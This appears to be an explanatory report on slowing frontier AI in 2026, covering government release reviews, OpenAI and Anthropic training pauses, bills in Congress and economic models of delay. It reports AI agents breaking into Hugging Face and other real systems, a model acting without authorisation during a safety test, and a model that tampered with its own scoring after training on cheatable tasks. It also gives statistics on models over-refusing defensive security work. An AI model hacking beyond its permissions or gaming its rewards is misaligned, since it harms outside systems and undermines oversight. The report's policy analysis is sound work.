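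OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month. It had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). About 20 companies got access on 26 June. The White House then cleared a general release after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, and the company scheduled it for 9 July, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

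The officials were worried about hacking. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the strongest version of the model found flaws in two web browsers but did not turn them into a complete attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "critical" level in its safety policy. Outsiders cannot easily compare this rating with the government's view. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told the federal centre that tests AI models to stop publishing its reviews while they carried out the June order.

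OpenAI used the 13 days for more testing, including checks on whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work. It agreed to the limit because it thought this was the best way to reach a wide release. But it objected to making such reviews permanent, since they keep useful tools from customers, including people who defend computer systems.

### Whether secret government control is deliberation

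Unlike a company's managers, the officials involved in government review answer to someone the public elected, the president. But critics with very different politics have objected that citizens and legislators cannot weigh the officials' reasons and rules if the officials keep them secret.

The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. It warns that a president could secretly approve a friendly company's model and hold back a rival's. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argues that a secret testing regime conflicts with the rule of law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June shutdown the worst kind of licensing, because the government acted arbitrarily and after the model was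 on sale.

Most of these critics think the government should have some power to intervene. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases if the law sets out a transparent, fair and clear process based on technical facts. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to write that process.

Officials have some grounds for secrecy, since publishing the details of a hacking test could help attackers and an emergency may leave no time for a hearing. But the government could still publish which kinds of model it reviews, who makes the decision and how a company can appeal, and it could explain emergency decisions afterwards. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and it was unclear whether companies under review could share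 their models with foreign governments.

### OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI voluntarily paused part of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, which can also teach it to cheat. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at publication.

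On 7 August OpenAI also decided that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in, might have reached the "critical" level for hacking. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws without human oversight. OpenAI slowed Astra's release and voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

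It is hard to say how much of the delay OpenAI would have accepted without a public embarrassment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company called its new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two weeks later a spokesperson said Astra was late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face". Both statements could be true, because the first was about the safeguards and the second was about the pause.

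OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems more strictly from the internet and extend its automated monitoring. When the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running it. OpenAI said that its security work had caused "great cost and delays" to research, but did not say how much it had spent.

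Astra reached the public in September, some weeks late. At first only a small group, including the US government, could use its full hacking abilities. In one test Astra refused 91.5% of hacking-related requests, compared with 59% for the strongest version of GPT-5.6. Strict refusals can also hurt defenders. During the July attack Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to protect itself, but they refused, so it used an open Chinese model instead.

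A pause can also benefit the company. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thinks more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without one. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he adds that how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considers the pause a good sign. She says pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not waiting for a fixed period.

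### Anthropic's partial pause

Anthropic took longer to tell the public about its own pause. On 14 August it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. On 31 August it disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks that summer, so the pause was probably under way on 14 August. The pause is compatible with the earlier statement because it covered only the riskier training exercises, but the public learned of it only after most of the training had resumed.

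The evidence came from security tests. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, and Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it stopped some tests as well as training. It then built a classifier to block attempts to leave a test environment and wrote stricter rules for outside testers. Some of the riskiest exercises stayed on hold until staff could review them.

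An experiment in the same report supports the case for stopping to repair faulty training. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks in which cheating could earn rewards. In simulations, the model would attack other computer systems and tamper with its own scoring. Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree.

Repairs may not be enough, however. In April Anthropic had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and stopped developing most new product features. The summer's incidents still happened, and Anthropic suspects that remaining flaws in its training contributed to them. It also thinks the earlier repairs may have prevented something worse.

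Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed both companies' pauses as a first step. But he told Nolan (2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. He also thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

### A later start and a 14-day wait

On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic has postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning from data, from November to January 2027. Mynavi News reports that the company wants to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Small-scale research continues. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others.

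Amodei said the delay would be "at least six weeks", according to Common Dreams. That is more than half the average time between Anthropic's main releases in early 2026. The company will wait longer if its safety and security work is not good enough in January. Because the company announced the delay in advance, outsiders can at least see whether the date changes again.

Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses new models to help build their successors. The wait begins when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier. Until it ends, staff will not use the model for research meant to make the next generation more capable, but they may use it for safety and security research once they have confirmed it is safe to use internally. This gives people time to study the model's behaviour before it can influence the next one. Amodei sees the wait as a first step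 towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

Two weeks is a short time to study a system that may behave differently from earlier ones. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that even the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants written into law would be "too fast". The 14-day wait applies only to Anthropic, which can shorten or end it.

### Comparing the cases

The table leaves out the 30-day framework, because the public does not know how the government has applied it.

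| Case | Who decided | Length | Main use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | Nearly 9 months | Research on misuse and detection |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 9 weeks until the public had a similar model | Safeguards and software repairs |
| Fable 5 | US government | 19 days | A new safeguard and private talks |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | 13 days | Further testing |
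| OpenAI's training pause | OpenAI | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | Isolation and monitoring |
| Anthropic's training pause | Anthropic | Several weeks, for riskier exercises | Monitoring and repairs |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | Anthropic | At least 6 weeks | Weight security and alignment |

Even companies in close competition can delay a model by a few weeks. OpenAI still released Astra in September, and Anthropic went ahead with its share sale in November. Governments can also act quickly against a model that runs on its developer's computers. Fable 5 became unavailable within hours of the Commerce Department's letter.

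Only the GPT-2 delay lasted long enough for a citizens' assembly to study the question and receive a reply, but nobody convened one. In the later cases, companies and officials spent the time on technical fixes, tests and private negotiations. This was reasonable for a specific security flaw, which citizens could not have repaired. But the public had no say in how much risk to accept or who should get access first.

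These cases can't show whether a year-long pause would be feasible. Customers will wait two weeks for a better model but might leave during a longer delay, which would also give rivals more time to catch up. The training pauses were also partial. METR found an acceleration at Anthropic over a period that included the summer pause, so a company can pause some of its training and still speed up overall.

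It is equally uncertain whether the delays prevented any harm, because nobody released the same model without a delay for comparison. A lack of reported harm after release could mean that the safeguards worked, that the danger was exaggerated, or that nobody has noticed the damage yet.

Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both asked METR to review their security incidents, but the public has only the companies' own statements about how much training they stopped and what it cost. Both were preparing to sell shares, so they had reasons to look careful without appearing to fall behind. The 2026 cases also involve only two companies and one government. A developer that considered a delay and decided against it would have had little reason to say so, so the public record probably makes laboratories look more willing to wait than they are.

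## Proposals to slow, sequence or condition AI development

Most delays to frontier models in 2026 lasted only weeks, and the developer chose or agreed to each one except the Fable 5 shutdown. Campaigners, legislators and some heads of AI laboratories now want longer or compulsory delays. Some would ban a kind of AI. Others would ration the compute that companies use for research, require approval before training or release, or stop the construction of data centres.

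### Earlier calls to stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of any AI system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. More than 1,000 scientists and industry leaders signed it. The letter called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if laboratories refused, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. No major laboratory paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, started a new laboratory, xAI, the same year.

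Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that the six-month pause proposed in a 2023 open letter made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. Studying them to learn how to control stronger AI would, in Amodei's view, have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so Amodei thinks an extra year or two to do so would now greatly reduce the danger. Supporters of the letter could reply that governments might have used the six months to hire experts and draft laws, however weak the models were.

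In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Requiring public buy-in would give the public a veto, but the statement leaves open how to measure it. No country has adopted the ban.

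Supporters of a pause often cite the recombinant DNA moratorium as a precedent. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued its own guidelines for the researchers it funded in 1976.

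Berg's group had several advantages that AI developers lack. Its members could name the experiments that worried them, and biologists could contain much of the danger with sealed cabinets and weakened bacteria. Most of the researchers depended on public grants, which a funder could withdraw, and few companies had money at stake.

Asilomar also gave the public almost no part in the decision. A better precedent for public deliberation came from Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT. In July 1976 its city council asked the universities to suspend the riskier DNA experiments while a board of residents, most of them not scientists, studied them. The board recommended letting the work continue with extra precautions, and the council agreed in February 1977. The pause lasted seven months and gave ordinary citizens a real decision to make, but it covered only one city.

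### A ban on superintelligence, with a pause until rules exist

The strictest of the 2026 proposals comes from Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. Their bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, after which companies would need approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

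The ban's definition of superintelligence is a weak point. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines it partly as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of mental tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models on sale today might already meet that definition, in which case the new department would have to supervise their destruction. The definition also covers AI capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity", which is closer to the danger the sponsors describe but much harder to test. The most important decision under the law, what counts as superintelligence, might therefore fall to department officials and their scientific advisers instead of Congress.

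Nobody can predict how long the pause would last, because it would end only when the department was running and had finished its rules. Federal rules on reporting cyberattacks will probably have taken almost five years to finish, and a similar delay here would make the pause close to a ban. Supporters might see this as an advantage because it would give the industry a strong reason to help officials finish. Under current law, developers are free to continue while rules are being written.

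The sponsors also argue that companies have already accepted the principle. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each said they would stop or pause if their technology outgrew their ability to make it safe. Anthropic has since withdrawn its promise. Some employees at leading laboratories support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong".

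A narrower ban would cover only AI that improves itself. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, wants to pause development of such AI and make companies liable for illegal acts by their AI, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). The pause would leave companies free to sell existing models. But AI already helps with much of the research at the leading laboratories, so officials would have to decide how much help counts as self-improvement.

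### Limits on compute and on AI that builds AI

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is the most detailed attempt to write down such limits. The project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, mainly wants to prevent human extinction or a permanent AI takeover. It wants strict limits to begin, at the latest, around the point when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. The US government would enforce the limits through auditors who could see almost everything an employee can.

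The simplest option is a full pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, so the chips would keep earning money. The project presents this as a stopgap until officials are ready to enforce a more flexible rule. Companies could partly get around the pause by preparing training data for later, and their researchers could still find more efficient ways to run existing models.

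Under the second option, companies would have to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The project assumes that the safety research would also improve capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on them would. In the first half of 2026, at most about a third of Anthropic's compute went to customers and free users, so their share would have to double.

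Auditors could count the chips that serve customers but would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, since much research does both. The project would therefore make companies publish the code and results from the safety share. A company that used those chips to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of the safety work to avoid revealing them, so the project suggests starting the safety share at about 5% and allowing some exceptions. It would also ban companies from training on customers' data or buying AI-generated data, because they could otherwise disguise training as sales.

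The third option would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. At the pace of Anthropic's main releases in early 2026, its researchers would be working with a model three or four releases old. Customers would often get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it to build another, whereas researchers now get it first. The rule would slow research most if AI was greatly speeding it up, so people who doubt that AI can do this have less reason to oppose the rule.

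Auditors would need to check what employees were doing with each model, and exceptions for safety work would bring back the problem of distinguishing it from other research. The project would drop the exceptions if companies abused them, but its members could then lose the best tools for safety work, which they most want to encourage.

The fourth option would cap the risk that a company's operations cause an irreversible catastrophe. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would require it to stay below a limit such as 1% a month. A company with strong safeguards could move faster than one without them. The project acknowledges that 1% is enormous compared with the American aviation standard, which allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It chose the limit for a scenario in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75%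 risk of AI takeover, an assumption most people who work on AI would dispute.

The project would prefer a well-run risk cap to its other rules, because limits on compute slow progress most when models are still fairly weak and the extra time is less valuable. But the assessors' estimates would depend on judgement. A president who wanted to punish one company could press them to raise its risk score, as critics feared with the secret testing framework, whereas a 70% rule applies to every company. The project would start with the simple rules and move to the risk cap as assessors gained experience.

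### Approval before training or release

Amodei wants developers to prove that each model is safe enough, rather than to limit how much research they do. In June 2026 he compared frontier AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, which can kill many people if their makers are careless. He proposed that outside testers check the most powerful models and that the government be able to block or reverse a release. The testers could work for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, or for private organisations that the government inspects. He also wanted protection against political favouritism.

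Anthropic's accompanying framework covers companies that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The training threshold is a tenth of the Illinois one. Anthropic also wants the government to review the criteria every year and eventually base them on what models can do. Companies would have to publish a risk report every six months and tell the agency about serious incidents within 15 days.

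In September Amodei went further, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He came to this view because AI research had accelerated since the summer and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed that companies bring in outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an understanding with authoritarian states.

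Anthropic could take only the first step alone. The second would need a waiver from the US government because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). For the third, Amodei imagined a speed limit on self-improving AI, like the treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear missiles. He called that "just at the edge of what is possible".

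Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them. Companies would have to assess risks before training a frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. Models that reached a given level of capability would have to meet matching safety standards, and officials could stop training or deployment if they did not. The government or auditors it approved would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies.

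The proposal that most directly affects pace would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's main releases in early 2026 came about 75 days apart, so under this rule a new model could do little to help build its immediate successor. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait, which is less than a fifth of that interval. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen it.

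Amodei also argues that slowing down would give society more time for public deliberation. Evaluators could study a model in ninety days, but even a permanent citizens' assembly would need longer, so the public could take part only by setting the standards in advance.

Testing achieves little if nobody acts on the results. Zvi notes that the major laboratories already test their models, but worries that a careless company could satisfy a reporting law with impressive-looking documents. Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept another as its own policy. Evaluators inside the company could expose a gap between the two, although Zvi thinks laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised. The value of testing therefore depends largely on whether officials can block a model in practice.

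Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Casar replied to Amodei's November essay, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." He again called for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. The two men disagree partly about whether such AI can be safe. Amodei believes it can, and promises that Anthropic would stop if the company changed its mind. He rejects a general pause because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay the benefits.

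### Three bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three main bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Who would test models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
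| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding safety standards and possible limits on the growth of capabilities |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

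Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the pace of development. The regulator could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or the resources it puts into them, and to keep people in charge of research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that officials could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, so the law would apply at the stage where self-improvement would happen. Companies would also be liable when their models' unintended acts affect outsiders.

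The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) dates from 19 November, and a full draft followed only about two weeks later. But most of the duties would start 18 months after the bill became law. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not start until July 2028, about seven releases later at Anthropic's early-2026 pace. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, which partly addresses the delay, although for those 18 months the secretary would have to use them without the tests and standards that the rest of the law provides.

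The FRONTIER Act suggests that sponsors may have to give up state rules to win support from both parties. Lori Trahan wrote the first version with Jay Obernolte, a Republican and computer engineer. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that this version would have replaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that it would also have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte is no longer a formal sponsor.

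Adam Schiff, who wrote the MONITOR Act, thinks voluntary limits fail because a careful company can fall behind a careless one. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that he sees "too much profit motive" and a "collective action problem" for the whole industry. The Trump administration already decides in practice when some models can be released, so his bill would partly put an existing power into public law.

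Democrats will control both houses from January, which improves the bills' chances of reaching a vote. President Trump could still veto them. In September he dismissed the industry's calls for a slowdown and asked when the leaders of any industry had sought rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so an override would need many Republican votes.

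### Preparing to slow down later

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, because society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter does not specify what would trigger a slowdown or who would enforce it, which probably made it easier for people with different views on timing to sign.

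Because nobody knows how AI will develop, advocates of "radical optionality" want governments to invest heavily now in information, expert staff and legal powers, so that they can respond quickly. This is an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, because officials who cannot yet tell which rule they will need can still build the capacity to write and enforce one.

The AI Futures Project wants the government to prepare by choosing and vetting auditors, deciding what they may see, and running a trial in which companies devote 5–20% of their compute to published safety research. It also wants companies to share more about their incidents and how they divide their compute. Its members disagree about whether strict limits would already be worthwhile, but all support trials.

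*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) suggests that companies adopt rough safety commitments before the details are settled and revise them often as they find out what goes wrong, much as they do with products. Research on AI's risks could take decades to mature, while rules written too early could be misguided and obstruct progress. However, a company can also revise a commitment when it becomes inconvenient. A law with regular reviews would keep some of the flexibility without leaving revisions to the company.

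People who want action now worry that preparation could become an excuse for delay. A government that waits for AI to automate all coding might change its mind, or might not agree that this had happened until AI had passed more dangerous milestones. Opponents of any slowdown worry instead that officials will use the tools for slowing AI once they have them. The AI Futures Project gives them some reason to worry, because it counts the precedent set by early limits as a benefit. But the Fable 5 shutdown showed that governments can intervene even without preparation.

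### Stopping new data centres

In March 2026, Sanders introduced a different kind of bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which he announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. The moratorium does not depend on any model reaching a dangerous level. Local governments can also block individual projects by refusing permits.

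A building site is easier to inspect than a training run because nobody can hide a large data centre. A moratorium would also press the industry to accept a law. The sponsors' summary of the bill, *Section by Section* (2026), begins with warnings from Musk and Amodei to show that the case for action does not come only from the industry's critics.

A moratorium on building data centres is a blunt and indirect way to slow frontier AI. Companies could find better algorithms for the chips they have, put newer chips into existing buildings or build abroad. Hospitals and businesses that wanted to use existing AI could face shortages and higher prices. Amodei thinks much of the hostility to data centres is an outlet for wider economic worries, which a building ban would not address. Supporters can reply that AI research still depends on compute, so a shortage would eventually slow it. That might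 take years, while a bill on training or internal use could have an effect at once.

### Objections to slowing down at all

#### Bureaucracy

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, says that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. An agency that took months over each model would keep useful tools from patients, scientists and people who defend computers. It would also have little reason to hurry, because officials are blamed for approving something dangerous but seldom for delaying something good.

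Amodei's own June essay supports part of this objection. He complains that new medicines typically take seven or eight years to get through American and European regulators, and he fears that those agencies will hold up treatments that AI discovers. He is less worried about regulatory delay for AI itself, because the dangers are larger and the technology moves faster. Reviews also need not take years, since the government's review of GPT-5.6 delayed its general release by 13 days. A law could set a deadline for each decision, though a short one might leave testers too little time with a difficult model.

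#### Access and power

Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, argued in 2024 for publishing model weights partly so that a few companies would not hold all the power. Rules that delay public release can concentrate power further, since a laboratory and its chosen partners may use a powerful model for months before anyone else. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher whom Willison (2026) quotes, pointed out that Anthropic was using its own best model for frontier research while trying to stop others from doing so. Howard, who does not want to slow AI down himself, suggested that a company serious about slowing down should instead give everyone else access to its top model and not use it to build the next one.

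This is a strong objection to proposals that cover only release. It is weaker against the nine-month rule, under which the public would often have a model before its developer could use it for AI research. But giving everyone access is also dangerous, because criminals would get the model.

#### Defence

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that if attackers have strong AI, a company that stops improving its own may be unable to find and repair flaws in time. Amodei agrees that well-built AI will be among the best defences against dangerous AI, but he still wants a slower pace. Most of the 2026 proposals try to address this concern by exempting safety and security work. The exemptions help only if auditors can recognise that work, but a model that is better at repairing software is usually also better at attacking it.

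#### Industry influence

Some critics suspect that the companies asking for rules want to write them in their own favour, which economists call regulatory capture. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his company, Anthropic, was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Scientific American reported similar doubts in June, when Anthropic called for an option to pause only days after confidentially filing for its listing. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches, adds that outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's latest delay to a training run, because they saw neither the original date nor the evidence that will decide when the run starts.

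The best evidence for this suspicion is a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators and that Politico published in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it harder for the government to stop a dangerous release. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly asked for stronger government powers. He may have changed his mind on his own or in response to criticism of the draft.

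Asking whom a rule would burden is more useful than asking about a company's motives, which do not settle whether the rule is good. Anthropic's June framework would exempt small developers, which weakens the usual complaint that large companies use regulation to crush start-ups. But if every frontier laboratory had to wait equally long, the leader would stay ahead. The bills in Congress also go beyond Anthropic's draft, so legislators have not simply copied the industry's proposals.

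#### China

The objection that most often ends discussion of a slowdown is that China would keep developing AI. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run Global Times also criticized Amodei's plan, describing it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance. That description has some basis, because Amodei combines his offer of talks with tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

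The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could slow down for a while without losing its lead. It estimates that American models are four to eight months ahead, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. If China came close to overtaking, the United States could speed up again. A slower pace might even protect the lead, since American laboratories cannot yet keep their models safe from government spies, and if they race to build a much stronger model, China could steal it almost at once.

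These figures are rough estimates from a group that favours slowing down, and Chinese companies might improve faster on their own than the group expects. Restarting could also be hard once researchers had moved to other work and customers to other suppliers. If the estimate is right, though, it limits what the United States can do alone. A year is nearly long enough to hold a deliberation like the French climate convention, but not to also pass the law that followed. The group thinks an international agreement could gain years or even decades. But it could also leave large stocks of chips idle, which countries could use to advance very quickly if the agreement collapsed.

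Several laboratory heads have said they would support slowing AI development if others did the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. In September the White House and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but neither government has agreed to slow development.

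## Economic models of when slowing down pays

If companies or governments agreed to slow AI down, they would still have to decide by how much. Economists have studied this decision by imagining a single decision-maker who controls the pace of AI and cares about everyone's welfare. This approach leaves out competition and shows what a slowdown could achieve if everyone complied. Delay deprives people of the benefits of better AI in the meantime, so it is worthwhile only if the extra time reveals a danger or reduces one.

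### Waiting to find out whether AI is safe

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. If the disaster strikes, some sectors that have switched cannot go back, and the harm continues. One of their examples is schools that cannot get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that students are learning less.

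Society starts with an estimate of the chance that a disaster is coming, and lowers it with every year that passes without one. In their numerical example the chance starts at 20%, and a disaster, if there is to be one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. By their formula, the estimate falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40. A sector should switch once

gain this year > μ × λ × η × L

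where μ is the current estimate that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and L is the present value of what it would then lose. As μ falls, more sectors pass this test, beginning with those where a disaster would do the least harm. Adoption should therefore be gradual, slow at first and faster later.

Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that a technology that improves faster can call for slower adoption. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60. They assume that the harm from a disaster grows in proportion to the technology's capabilities, and they discount the future at 4% a year. The present value of a permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year is then about 71 times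 the first year's loss, but at 3.8% it is 500 times. The benefits lost by delaying adoption a few years are small compared with losses of that size.

If the harm in a sector would be smaller than what the technology produces there, faster growth instead calls for faster adoption, though adoption should still be gradual. The exact numbers of years deserve little weight. In the slower case, the new technology is only about 13% better than the old one after 20 years, so waiting forgoes very little. The formula does not work for growth above the discount rate, so it cannot be applied to the very rapid growth that some people expect from AI.

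Another assumption in this model matters even more for policy, namely that society learns about the danger just by waiting, however few sectors use the technology. If people learn mainly from use, a slow start also slows the learning. The economist Joshua Gans studied that case and found that learning from use generally favours faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might teach people how to use a technology safely, which would be a reason to try it in a few sectors first.

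They also find that companies adopt a new technology too fast when they bear only part of the harm. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but setting it would require detailed knowledge of the harms. A simpler policy is to ban the technology in the riskiest sectors until it has a longer safety record, which resembles the EU's approach of regulating AI by use. Neither policy would slow a laboratory that used a new model only for its own research.

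### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two ways of learning. A company learns by doing when it scales a technology up, and learns by waiting when it holds the scale fixed and lets time reveal side effects. They assume that nobody can scale the technology back down, which makes learning by doing risky. Learning by waiting delays the benefits.

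In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a company knows at least as much as its regulator but is too willing to take risks, either because other people bear some of the harm or because it captures an outsized share of the gains. The regulator does not know exactly what the company has learned or how skewed its incentives are. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by using an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period. The regulator raises the cap as reassuring evidence arrives and leaves it unchanged after bad news.

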